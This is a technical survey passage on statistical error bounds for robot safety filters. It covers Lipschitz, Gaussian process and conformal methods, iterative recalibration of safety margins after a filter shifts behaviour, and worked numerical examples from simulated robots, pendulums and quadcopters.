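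The balls must be large enough to connect the domain, because the planner cannot cross gaps between them, but L and the model error grow if the balls are too large. Chou and colleagues start from the smallest radius that connects the domain and increase it for as long as the feedback controller remains valid and planning becomes easier. Their planner took between one and nine minutes per plan on average, which is far too slow for a control cycle. A filter could still check whether a proposed state and action lie in the domain, since this only requires finding the nearest data point.

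### Estimating L from the same data

The steepest slope between any two recorded errors is a lower bound on L, because the error may change faster between the data points or beyond them. Suppose the robot's recordings cover commands from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, and the error there changes by at most 0.05 m/s per 1 m/s of command. A builder who sets L = 0.05 gets a bound of 0.09 m/s at a command of 0.2 m/s, where the real error can be 0.25 m/s.

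Knuth and colleagues estimate L with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They draw many batches of random pairs of points from the domain and record the steepest slope in each batch. If the slopes have a finite upper limit, these batch maxima should approximately follow a distribution with a definite upper end. They fit this distribution, take its upper end and add an allowance for uncertainty in the fit. They chose the allowance so that each estimate would be high enough with probability 97.5 per cent. Their safety guarantee depends on three such estimates, which lowers its probability to about 93 per cent.

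This probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the maxima follow the expected distribution, but passing it shows only that the samples are consistent with that distribution. The samples must also be independent and come from the whole domain, so the builder has to put the system into random states and apply random actions. This is easy in a simulator, where Knuth and colleagues used a million extra samples for the quadrotor, but it is slow on a real robot and dangerous near an obstacle. Logs from a running filter can't replace these samples, because consecutive states on a trajectory depend on each other.

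Noise also makes the estimate unusable, because two measurements with the same input but different outputs have an infinite slope between them. To address this, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022, *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*) learned a bound that covers both noise and model error and varies across the state space. They tested it on a small real quadrotor and a wheeled robot, but still used extreme value theory to estimate the constants.

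Predictive filters must also bound the error over many steps. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that Lipschitz-based estimates of this error can become prohibitively large. For example, if each step can increase the existing deviation by 10 per cent and add 1 cm of new error, the bound after 20 steps is 57 cm. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter and trusted-domain planners therefore use feedback to pull the system back towards the plan.

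### Gaussian process bounds

A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives a prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every input z. It uses a kernel, a function that sets how similar the values at two inputs should be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2l²), where s is the distance between the inputs and l is a length-scale. With this kernel, σ is small near the data and returns to 1, its value before any data, several length-scales away.

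The usual interpretation of σ treats the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process, which real dynamics are not. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, instead proved a bound for a fixed unknown function f. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z), where β = B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

for all inputs and all times at once. R limits the measurement noise. Γ is the most that the measurements taken so far could have revealed about f, wherever the builder had taken them. B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the space of functions that the kernel generates, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm is larger for functions that vary more. For a safety filter, f could be one component of the model error, with a separate Gaussian process for each component.

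Suppose that B = 0.5, R = 0.02, Γ = 10 and δ = 0.05 for the robot. Then β is about 0.61. At cruising speed, where plenty of data might bring σ down to 0.05, the bound is 0.03 m/s. If l = 0.5 m/s and all the data come from driving at 1 m/s, σ is about 0.96 at a command of 0.2 m/s, and the bound is 0.58 m/s. This is twice the Lipschitz bound of 0.29 m/s, partly because these values of B and l allow the error to change much faster with the command than L = 0.3 does.

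The Gaussian process bound holds even when the controller chooses its own data. In the proof, f is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. The noise must average to zero given everything that has happened so far, but each new input may depend on all the earlier inputs and measurements. Chowdhury and Gopalan needed this property because their algorithm uses past results to choose its next experiment. A filter does much the same when it intervenes. If it slows the robot from 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s, the bound remains valid, and σ starts large and shrinks as measurements at the new speed arrive. The same change would break the exchangeability that split conformal prediction relies on. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) argues that an older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori may suit this kind of online learning better.

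The weak point is B. For the squared exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ (B/l) ‖z − z′‖,

so choosing B and l also means choosing a Lipschitz constant, here 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the recorded errors have a slope of 0.3 somewhere, then B must be at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But no recorded slope can show that B is large enough, which is the same difficulty as with L. The norm limit also implies that |f| never exceeds B, so the bound levels off at β far from the data. If B is too small, the filter will apply a moderate, steady margin in states that nobody has visited, and nothing in its output will look suspicious.

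Researchers have examined this problem most closely in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller by experiment and tries only settings that a Gaussian process bound predicts to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that numerical methods can generally estimate only lower bounds on the norm. It also says there is no known practically relevant case where anyone has used the norm's standard series form to turn realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites experiments in which an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure in practice that algorithms relying on a numerical norm bound are safe.

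Some researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because setting B too high makes the algorithm overly cautious, while setting it too low may lead to unsafe experiments. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that over-estimates the norm. In the alternative from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the user supplies a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise instead of a bound on the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that a Lipschitz constant is similarly hard to estimate, but an engineer can at least reason about one in physical units, for example by asking how much a motor's speed error could change between two commands.

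*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that a squared exponential kernel with too short a length-scale still gives a valid bound, though it may be wider than necessary. A short length-scale is therefore the safer choice when the right one is uncertain. If the true function lies outside the kernel's function space, the bound needs a larger noise variance, a larger standard deviation and an extra offset that depends on the measurements. The increase in noise variance is proportional to the number of data points, and calculating it requires a known limit on how wrong the kernel is.

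Abrupt changes are a more serious problem. If the robot's error jumps where carpet meets tiles, the error function is discontinuous. The squared exponential kernel's space contains only continuous functions, so no finite B is large enough. σ may still be small a few centimetres onto the tiles because there is data from the nearby carpet. No finite Lipschitz constant covers the jump either, so the builder would need a separate model for each surface.

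### Weighted conformal bounds

Weighted conformal prediction, which here favours calibration points near the new input, guarantees

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d_TV(Sⁱ, S^test),

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration point i. S^test is the joint distribution of the calibration errors and the new error, and Sⁱ is the same distribution after the new error and the i-th calibration error swap places. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the errors are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, the sum is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

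Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give each calibration point the weight ρ^d before normalisation, where d is its distance from the new state and action and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The new point has weight 1, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. The bound is the smallest value for which errors no larger than it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, so it is finite only if the calibration points together hold at least that share.

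Suppose that 1,000 calibration points all lie at distance d from the new input, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The condition for a finite bound is

1000 × 0.5^d / (1 + 1000 × 0.5^d) ≥ 0.9, or 1000 × 0.5^d ≥ 9,

which holds up to d ≈ 6.8. Beyond that distance the bound is infinite, whatever the calibration errors were. Ten times as much data at the same distance would extend the limit only to about 10.1. With ρ = 0.9 and the original 1,000 points, it would be about 45. The distance at which the bound becomes infinite therefore depends heavily on ρ, which the builder chooses, and not on how the robot behaves out there.

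A finite bound may still have poor coverage. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes gradually, so that the total variation distance between the error distributions at two inputs is at most a constant ε times the distance between the inputs. Swapping two errors can change their joint distribution by up to twice that total variation distance. At d = 6 in the example, the calibration points hold 94 per cent of the weight. If ε = 0.01, the loss of coverage is at most 0.94 × 2 × 0.01 × 6 ≈ 0.11, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to about 79 per cent. If ε = 0.08, the guaranteed coverage falls to zero, although the filter still computes a finite bound.

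Gradual change in this sense is a strong requirement because total variation compares probabilities, not the sizes of errors. In a deterministic system, the error at a given input is a fixed number, and the total variation distance between two different fixed errors is 1, however close they are. Noise makes the distributions overlap, but ε can still be large. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation s and its mean changes by L per unit of distance, ε is about 0.4L/s. For L = 0.3 and s = 0.05 this gives 2.4, which is far too large for a useful guarantee at any distance that matters to the robot. Srinivasan and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so the randomness in their error distributions must come from which inputs the data contain. Nobody knows ε for a real machine either, so their experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

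The theorem also gives a simpler bound on the loss of coverage, which depends on the smallest difference between the distances of any two calibration points. When two points are equally far away, this bound becomes infinite, even if the actual loss is small. A builder should use the full weighted sum instead.

### A planner that leaves its training data

Srinivasan and colleagues use the weighted bound in a predictive controller that can cross unsupported regions. One neural network predicts the next state, and another estimates the size and direction of the prediction error. The weighted conformal step scales this estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the error. The ellipsoid can be long in directions where the model is unreliable and short in others, whereas a ball has to be as wide in every direction as it is in the worst one.

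At each control step, the controller optimises a path and its feedback together, using system level synthesis. It computes a tube of states the system could reach if every error stayed inside its ellipsoid, and keeps the tube clear of obstacles. The cost function favours paths near the calibration data. The controller then applies the first action, adds the observed error to the calibration set and plans again.

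Srinivasan and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead and allow a failure probability of 0.1/15 at each step, so a whole plan has a nominal failure probability of at most 10 per cent, before any loss of coverage from distribution shift. But the controller replans after every step, and the probabilities keep adding up. After 150 steps, the total reaches 100 per cent and the guarantee no longer limits the risk, even without distribution shift. The small α at each step also shortens the distance over which the error bound is finite. In the example with 1,000 points and ρ = 0.5, the bound would become infinite beyond a distance of about 2.7 instead of 6.8.

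In the most relevant simulation, the training data for a car covered two separate strips of ground. Between them, the car slipped and its steering pulled towards an obstacle, and every route to the goal crossed this area. The plain controller, which had no margin, failed in 2 of 10 runs. A version with balls of fixed size failed in 1, and a version with state-dependent ellipsoids failed in none. The average minimum distance from the obstacle was 1.32, 1.38 and 1.46 m respectively. These results favour the ellipsoids, but 10 runs each is a small sample. If the plain controller and the ellipsoid version were equally reliable and 2 of their 20 runs failed, both failures would occur with the plain controller about 24 per cent of the time.

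A simulated quadcopter had to fly around a sphere surrounded by a layer of unfamiliar downward acceleration. The ellipsoid version succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the plain controller in 4. One of the ellipsoid version's two failures was numerical and did not cause a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues had blended the learned ellipsoids with balls in this test to make them less conservative, and they suggest that the tubes may need to expand faster. The ellipsoid version took 222 milliseconds per planning step on average, against 63 for the plain controller.

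Adding new errors to the calibration set helps the bound adapt, but it may violate the independence that the theorem assumes, because consecutive errors on a trajectory are correlated. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the theorem is sufficient when the original calibration set is large. That argument is weakest far from the data, where the old points get less weight. For example, if 1,000 old points lie at distance 6 and 20 new, correlated points lie at distance 0.5, the new points have nearly half the calibration weight.

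A larger calibration set can even slow the bound's adaptation. In another test, Srinivasan and colleagues started the car outside its training region and varied the calibration set from 2,250 to 4,250 points. The prediction errors initially lay outside the ellipsoids and moved inside as new data arrived. This happened sooner with the smaller sets because they contained fewer small errors from familiar states, which kept the bound low. The bound may not adapt in time for a safety filter, since the filter's first intervention may have to prevent a collision.

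### Region-wise bounds for a change of policy

When a filter changes the policy, it may mostly change how often the robot visits each kind of situation, while the errors in any given situation stay the same. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car's dynamics are known, and the errors are in a neural network's predictions of where pedestrians will walk. The pedestrians react to the car, so the network takes the car's planned speeds as an input.

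They divide the input space into regions and compute a separate bound for each. Within a region, they assume that the error distributions at any two inputs differ in total variation by at most L_R times the distance between them. If the region has diameter Δ, a new policy can then change the region's overall error distribution by at most L_RΔ, however it redistributes its visits within the region. To compensate, they use a higher quantile of the region's calibration errors:

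bound for the region = quantile of the errors at level 1 − α + L_RΔ.

With α = 0.15, as in their experiments, and L_RΔ = 0.1, the bound is the 95th percentile instead of the 85th. The method requires L_RΔ < α, so the regions must be small when L_R is large. For the noisy robot above, with a total variation constant of 2.4 per m/s, a region must span less than 0.0625 m/s of commanded speed. Each region also needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 errors for a finite bound at the 95 per cent level. The pedestrian predictor takes nine planned speeds as inputs, and dividing each into two ranges would create 512 regions.

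The margin and the policy again depend on each other, since a new plan may fall in a region with a different bound. Wang, Feng and colleagues handle this with two nested loops. The inner loop optimises the plan with fixed bounds, and the outer loop looks up the bounds for the new plan and repeats. If the new plan is unsafe under its own bounds, the algorithm returns the previous plan.

In simulations by Wang, Feng and colleagues, L_R = 0 gave ordinary split conformal prediction within each region and a collision rate of about 3.5 per cent. Raising L_R widened the bounds and eventually reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent. Larger regions increased collisions because plentiful data from slow driving diluted the larger errors at high speed. The experiment does not show which L_R to choose in advance. They suggest estimating it from operating data or from physical limits, and note that the error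 distribution can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing.

The same reasoning would apply to errors in a robot's own dynamics model, but only in regions that the calibration runs visited. If the nominal controller never drove the robot slowly near an obstacle, there are no recorded errors for that region from which to compute a quantile. Region-wise bounds can therefore correct for a filter that makes rare situations common, but they can't account for situations the filter creates that are missing from the calibration data.

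### Choosing between the bounds

For a low-dimensional system with little noise, a Lipschitz bound inside a trusted domain is the easiest to check, provided the builder can sample the domain at random. A Gaussian process suits noisy systems that collect data while the filter is running, if the builder can justify a value of B. With large datasets, though, exact calculation requires a lot of computation because it inverts a matrix with one row per data point. Weighted conformal prediction works with any neural network and with large datasets, but far from the data its coverage depends on a constant that nobody has measured. Region-wise bounds are a better choice when the filter mainly changes how often the system visits familiar situations. All of these bounds assume that the error function stays the same, so a change such as motor wear can invalidate any of them.

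| Bound | Main assumption | As the system leaves the data | What breaks it | Data chosen by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | The error changes by at most L per unit of distance | Grows in proportion to distance | L too small, or a jump in the dynamics | Valid if L is known, but unsuitable for estimating L |
| Gaussian process | The kernel is suitable, and B and R are large enough | Grows, then levels off at β | B too small, or a function outside the kernel's space | Allowed by the proof |
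| Weighted conformal | The error distribution changes gradually | Coverage falls, and the bound eventually becomes infinite | Abrupt changes, or very little noise | May violate independence |
| Region-wise conformal | The error distribution changes gradually within each region | No finite bound in regions without data | Regions too large, or abrupt changes in behaviour | New policies allowed in calibrated regions |

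## Recomputing the safety margin after the filter changes behaviour

The bounds in the previous section extend measured errors to states that nobody has visited. A builder can instead run the robot with the filter on, measure the errors there and compute a new margin. But the new margin changes the robot's behaviour again, so the measurements are already out of date when the filter starts to use them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add a budget to the measured error, which covers the most that the next change of margin can add to it. Their procedure works in episodes, numbered j = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

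1. Run the robot n times with margin r_j, from randomly drawn starting states, and record the largest model error in each run.
2. Take a high quantile of these n errors, q_j, which bounds the error under the current filter.
3. Choose the next margin, r, so that it is at least q_j plus the budget.
4. Switch the filter to the new margin and start again with new runs.

### Carrying a bound over to the next margin

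Step 3 uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that an adversary may have altered by a limited amount. Here the alteration is the builder's own change of margin. Suppose this change can raise the largest error in a run by at most M, whatever the starting state. Imagine running the robot twice from the same starting state, first with the old margin and then with the new one. The largest error in the first run is at most q_j with probability at least 1 − α, so the largest error in the second is at most q_j + M with at least the same probability. The builder doesn't have to make these paired runs. Starting states come from the same distribution in every episode, so real runs with the new margin have the same distribution of errors as the imagined second run.

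Because M is an amount of error, not a difference between probabilities, the argument still works when the old and new errors fall in separate ranges. Weighted conformal prediction gives no useful bound in that case.

Ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over many possible calibration sets. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for the one set that the builder has. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration runs should give a margin that covers at least 1 − α of new runs. They get this by replacing α with a smaller number,

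ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

and taking the ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉-th smallest error as q_j. With n = 200, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ᾱ is about 0.013, and q_j is the 198th smallest of the 200 errors. The ordinary rule would take the 181st. Because ᾱ must be positive, these settings require at least 150 runs per episode, while the ordinary rule gives a finite bound from 9. For α = 0.05, the minimum rises to 600.

### The update rule

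The budget depends on the next margin, which the builder has not chosen yet. Let κ be the most that the largest error in a run can change for each unit of change in the margin. The budget is then κ|r − r_j|, and the next margin must satisfy

r ≥ q_j + κ|r − r_j|.

The builder wants the smallest such r. If r is at most r_j, then |r − r_j| = r_j − r, and collecting the terms in r gives (1 + κ)r ≥ q_j + κr_j. If r is larger than r_j, the same step gives (1 − κ)r ≥ q_j − κr_j. For κ < 1, the smallest solution is therefore

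r = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j,
r = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j.

Suppose κ = 0.3 and the current margin is 2.0. If the measured quantile is 1.6, the margin was larger than necessary, and the rule lowers it to 2.2/1.3 ≈ 1.69. This change of 0.31 could raise the error by up to 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09, so the new margin covers the possible total of 1.6 + 0.09 = 1.69. If the measured quantile is 2.4, the margin was too small, and the rule raises it to 1.8/0.7 ≈ 2.57. The budget for the increase in error is then 0.3 × 0.57 ≈ 0.17.

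The rule adds a budget whether the margin shrinks or grows, because κ limits the size of the change in error but not its sign. A smaller margin lets the robot drive faster and closer to obstacles, which may increase the error. A larger margin makes it brake earlier, which may also increase the error if the model predicts slow driving badly.

If κ is 1 or more and q_j is above r_j, no margin satisfies the condition, because every increase could add at least as much error as it covers. If q_j is below r_j, the margin can be lowered for any κ. For example, with κ = 3, r_j = 2.0 and q_j = 1.6, the first formula gives 7.6/4 = 1.9. A builder who is unsure about κ is therefore better off starting with a margin that is too large and reducing it slowly.

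With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, a new run in the next episode stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − α. As before, this guarantee requires every state to have an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition with the new margin.

### How large κ is

κ is the product of two sensitivities. The first, L_U, is how much the filter's command changes per unit of margin. The second, β, is how much the largest error in a run changes per unit of change in the command. For runs of length T, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the following value of β is large enough:

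β = L_eu + (L_ex + L_eu L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1), where Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

The Lipschitz constants L_x and L_u limit how fast the true dynamics change with the state and the action, L_ex and L_eu do the same for the model error, and L_π limits how fast the filter's command changes with the state. The first term is the direct effect of a different command on the error. The rest accounts for the different states the robot then reaches, which lead to further differences in the commands. In the formula, these differences grow exponentially throughout the run.

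For the robot in the corridor, this makes the formula almost useless. Suppose again that the error depends only on the commanded speed and changes by at most 0.3 m/s per 1 m/s of command, so L_eu = 0.3 and L_ex = 0. With γ = 1 per second, the command changes by at most 1 m/s per metre of distance and by at most 1 m/s per 1 m/s of margin, so L_π = 1 and L_U = 1. The true speed changes by at most 1.3 m/s per 1 m/s of command and does not depend on position, so L_u = 1.3 and L_x = 0. The formula then reduces to

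κ = 0.3 e^(1.3T).

This exceeds 1 for any run longer than 0.93 seconds, and it is about 200 for a run of five seconds.

The real κ is at most 0.3 for a run of any length. A robot with a larger margin slows down earlier, so it is then further from the obstacle and the filter allows it more speed. As a result, the commands under two margins never differ by more than the margins do. The formula does not account for this because a Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the filter reacts to a change of position, but not whether the reaction moves two trajectories together or apart.

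The builder has to estimate κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow β to be estimated from the calibration data if the probability that the estimate is too low is known and added to δ. A simple way to estimate κ is to run the robot from the same starting states with two different margins, and divide the change in the largest error by the change in margin. Like any slope from recorded data, this is only a lower bound on κ. The builder also needs a region that contains every trajectory for every margin under consideration, because the Lipschitz constants have to hold throughout it.

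### Whether the margin settles

The goal is to find a margin r* equal to the error quantile that results from using it. If κ < 1, at most one such margin exists. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that after an update, the distance from r* is at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times the previous distance, plus the sampling error in q_j divided by 1 − κ. The factor of 2 arises because the quantile can move by up to κ times the distance and the budget can add up to the same amount.

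This factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.3 it is 0.86, so the proof guarantees only slow progress toward r*. If the sampling error never exceeds C, the margin eventually comes within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 10C at κ = 0.3. At κ = 0.5 the factor is 2, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the margin settles, although it still may.

The safety guarantee for a single episode does not depend on convergence. However, each episode has its own probability δ of an unlucky calibration set, and bounding the probability that at least one episode fails means adding these probabilities. With δ = 0.05, the total reaches 1 after 20 episodes. To keep the total at 0.05 over 20 episodes, the builder needs δ = 0.0025, which raises the minimum number of runs per episode from 150 to 300 for α = 0.1.

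### The maze and the pendulum

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot that crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles. The model predicts that the robot moves exactly as commanded, but near an obstacle its true velocity turns by up to 32 degrees. Each of the 20 episodes had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. The researchers compared the budgeted rule with no margin, a margin calibrated once, and naive updating, which sets the next margin to q_j without a budget.

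The second test was stabilizing an inverted pendulum. The controller uses a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from the upright position and has to shrink at a set rate. The margin r tightens this condition just as it tightens a barrier condition. There were 10 episodes, each with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The table shows the final episode of each experiment.

| | No margin | Calibrated once | Naive updating | With the budget |
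|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: margin | 0 | 2.246 | 2.336 | 2.380 |
| Maze: coverage | 0% | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Maze: safe runs | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum: margin | 0 | 0.5271 | 0.5272 | 0.5282 |
| Pendulum: coverage | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum: stable runs | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the maze, only the budgeted rule reached the target. Its margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within two episodes, much faster than the proof guarantees. The three positive margins differ by at most 6 per cent, which suggests that the largest errors of most runs lie in a narrow band. If so, a slightly larger margin adds a lot of coverage. The coverage of 99.8 per cent is well above the target, partly because the rule already starts from the 198th of 200 errors.

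The value κ = 0.3 in the maze cannot come from the worst-case formula. Away from the obstacles, the nominal controller changes its command by 0.6 m/s per metre, so over a run of 12 seconds the exponential term alone is at least e^7.2, or about 1,300. The high coverage is evidence that 0.3 was large enough, but the guarantee applies only if 0.3 is a true upper limit.

On the pendulum, calibrating once was enough because the error hardly depended on the margin. The budgeted rule used κ = 0.8 and started from a margin of 2.0. If q_j stays at 0.527, each update removes 56 per cent of the remaining gap between the margin and q_j, and nine updates bring the margin to 0.528, which matches the table. This suggests that a builder can quickly check for shift by comparing the error quantiles at two very different margins. If they are the same, there is little shift to correct, and more episodes would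 add little.

In a third simulation, because of the shift, calibrating the margin only once left it too large. A quadcopter had to fly between columns with a radius of 2 m. With an initial margin of 2.0, it avoided the whole course. Calibrating under that margin reduced it to 0.671, and the quadcopter then entered the course but got stuck. Large margins made it stop and start abruptly, and the model predicted these manoeuvres badly, so the calibration included errors that a smaller margin would have avoided. Repeated updates reduced the margin until the quadcopter could pass between the columns at the required distance.

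### A failed bound and an accident

When the margin was calibrated only once, the error bound failed in a third of the maze runs, but all 500 runs were safe. The calculation used earlier for runs without an exceedance therefore puts the long-term rate of unsafe runs below about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

One explanation is the direction of the simulated error, which turns the robot's velocity the same way all around an obstacle and so pushes the robot towards the obstacle on one side and away from it on the other. The timing of the error also matters. Because the error grows with the commanded speed, it can peak while the robot is passing an obstacle at a distance where the barrier condition does not limit its action.

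When coverage is 66.8 per cent, the theorem ensures safety in only 66.8 per cent of runs. The remaining safe runs depend on features of this maze that the theorem does not account for. In the one-dimensional example with the wrong sign, every run that exceeded the margin also left the safe set. With a faster nominal controller or a different arrangement of obstacles, maze runs that now exceed the margin harmlessly could likewise end in collisions. A builder should therefore record coverage as well as collisions.

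### When other agents react

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the same update rule to a car that plans a path among pedestrians. The error is the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, and the car must stay outside a tube of radius r around the predicted path. The sensitivity β limits how far a pedestrian's path can move when the car's plan changes. The guarantee has the same form as for the barrier filter. In each episode, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided that some plan avoids the tube.

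In the simulation, the pedestrian moves off the predicted path in response to the approaching car, but the predictor ignores this effect. With the budget, the radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target. Without it, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stopped changing. A radius of about 0.54, based on old data, gave a more efficient path, but coverage again fell to near zero.

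A second simulation, with five other quadcopters, showed almost no shift. The budgeted rule reduced the radius from 8 m to 3.8 m in one update and to about 1 m after five. But all the rules, including those without a budget, avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among agents that also avoided them, so a change in one agent's behaviour affected them little.

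The main drawback of this method is that the builder must supply a bound on how strongly people react to the car, which no equation of motion provides. The car simulation also used 1,000 runs per episode. A more exact version of the rule replaces κ|r − r_j| with β times the actual difference between the old and new plans. This version needs no estimate of L_U, but it has to solve the planning problem again for every candidate radius, which took too much computation for the quadcopters.

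Binny and Dixit leave out the budget and look directly for a stable constraint tightening, which is the extra distance that a predictive controller keeps from other agents. They run the controller, recalibrate the tightening from the new trajectories, move most of the way towards the new value and repeat. The process converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the trajectories change with the tightening, and the second is how much the recalibrated tightening changes with the trajectories. This condition corresponds to κ < 1, which is weaker than κ < 1/3, but the method guarantees safety only at the stable point.

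In their simulation with two vehicles, the collision rate fell, rose and fell again over five iterations. The first iteration had no tightening, and 42.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The rate then went to 0, 6.5, 2.5 and finally 0.5 per cent. It dropped to 0 because the tightening was far too large. The other vehicle left its predicted region in only 0.2 per cent of cases, when the design allowed 15 per cent, and some runs ended in deadlock. With the final tightening, 96.5 per cent of runs reached the goal without a collision, compared with 90.5 per cent for a single calibration with the same total amount of data.

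When three vehicles all used a tightening, the error was in the opposite direction. After a single calibration, vehicles left their predicted regions in 40.4 per cent of cases, four times the allowed rate. Again, far fewer collided, at 2.3 per cent. Repeated calibration reduced the 40.4 per cent to 11.0 per cent, but 87.5 per cent of runs succeeded, slightly below the 88.5 per cent for a single calibration. The success rate rose to 97 per cent only when Binny and Dixit also retrained the predictor in each iteration.

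With three vehicles and a fixed predictor, the point where the tightening appeared to settle was unstable. If the iterations continued past the stopping rule, the tightening began to oscillate, especially when each update moved most of the way to the new value. A builder using this method should therefore run a few more iterations after it appears to have converged, preferably in simulation.

### Capping the change in the policy

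Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the change in behaviour itself. Their method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and a new policy π that performs better but may be unsafe. Both policies choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method uses a policy in between, which chooses action a in situation x with probability proportional to

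min{ π(a|x), c π₀(a|x) }.

The number c caps the density ratio, which is how much more likely an action is under the new policy than under the safe one. A very small c gives the safe policy, and a very large c gives the new policy.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, which is always safe, or on the right, which causes a collision one time in five. The safe policy goes right 10 per cent of the time and the new policy 90 per cent, so their collision rates are 2 and 18 per cent. With c = 1, the formula gives 0.1 for each side, because that is the smaller of the two policies' probabilities. After rescaling, the robot goes each way half the time and collides in 10 per cent of runs. If that rate is acceptable, c = 1 is the correct cap.

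The collision rates are not known in advance, so the method estimates them from data collected under the safe policy. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often, and assumes the unknown next outcome is the worst possible. It then raises the cap c from a small value and stops just before the estimated loss exceeds α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single data point. If a collision counts as a loss of 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8 per cent.

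The method was also tested on tasks without a physical robot. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The method kept violations at the 20 per cent target, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than one trained without a cap on violations. In another, a language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy a set of rules. Without the cap, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80 per cent. A moderate cap reduced this share and led to slightly better sequences, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts.

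The method needs no Lipschitz constant for the robot or its surroundings, because the builder knows both policies exactly. But it needs extra computation during operation, because it draws actions from one policy and rejects some so that the rest have the right distribution. The exact weights in the proof also require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

The method is hard to apply to a safety filter for two further reasons. A barrier function filter returns a single action in each state, and where two such filters return different actions, their density ratio is zero or infinite, so the builder would have to add randomness to both. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same, but each action a robot takes affects the next situation. Treating a whole run as one action would avoid this problem, but the ratios for its steps would then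 multiply. If each of ten steps has a ratio of 2, the ratio for the run is 1,024, and a few old runs would dominate the estimate.

### What the first episode rests on

All of these methods need a starting point before any data exist under the new filter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take the first margin, r_0, as given and do not require it to be safe, so their guarantee begins with the second episode. In the maze, r_0 came from a calibration with zero margin, under which almost three quarters of runs are unsafe. Binny and Dixit's first iteration has the same problem, with a collision rate of 42.5 per cent. Prinster and colleagues need a policy already known to be safe, which for a robot might be a slow controller that has driven the same corridor for months.

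For the planner among pedestrians, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the first margin, r_0, is safe and suggest choosing it large enough for any plan. This is reasonable for pedestrians, because walking speed limits how far they can stray. If a pedestrian's velocity differs from the prediction by at most 2 m/s, a radius of 10 m is enough for five seconds. The assumption is less reasonable for errors in the model of the robot's own dynamics. These can grow with the margin, as they did for the quadcopter, so the first margin is safe only if it covers the errors it causes.

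The builder therefore needs information about the error from outside the procedure, such as a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the corridor robot's error is 0.05 m/s at cruising speed, L = 0.3, and the filter changes the commanded speed by at most 1 m/s. The error in the first episode is then at most 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.35 m/s, so r_0 = 0.35 m/s is enough. κ cannot replace this calculation because it compares two margins of the same filter, not the change from running without a filter to running with one.

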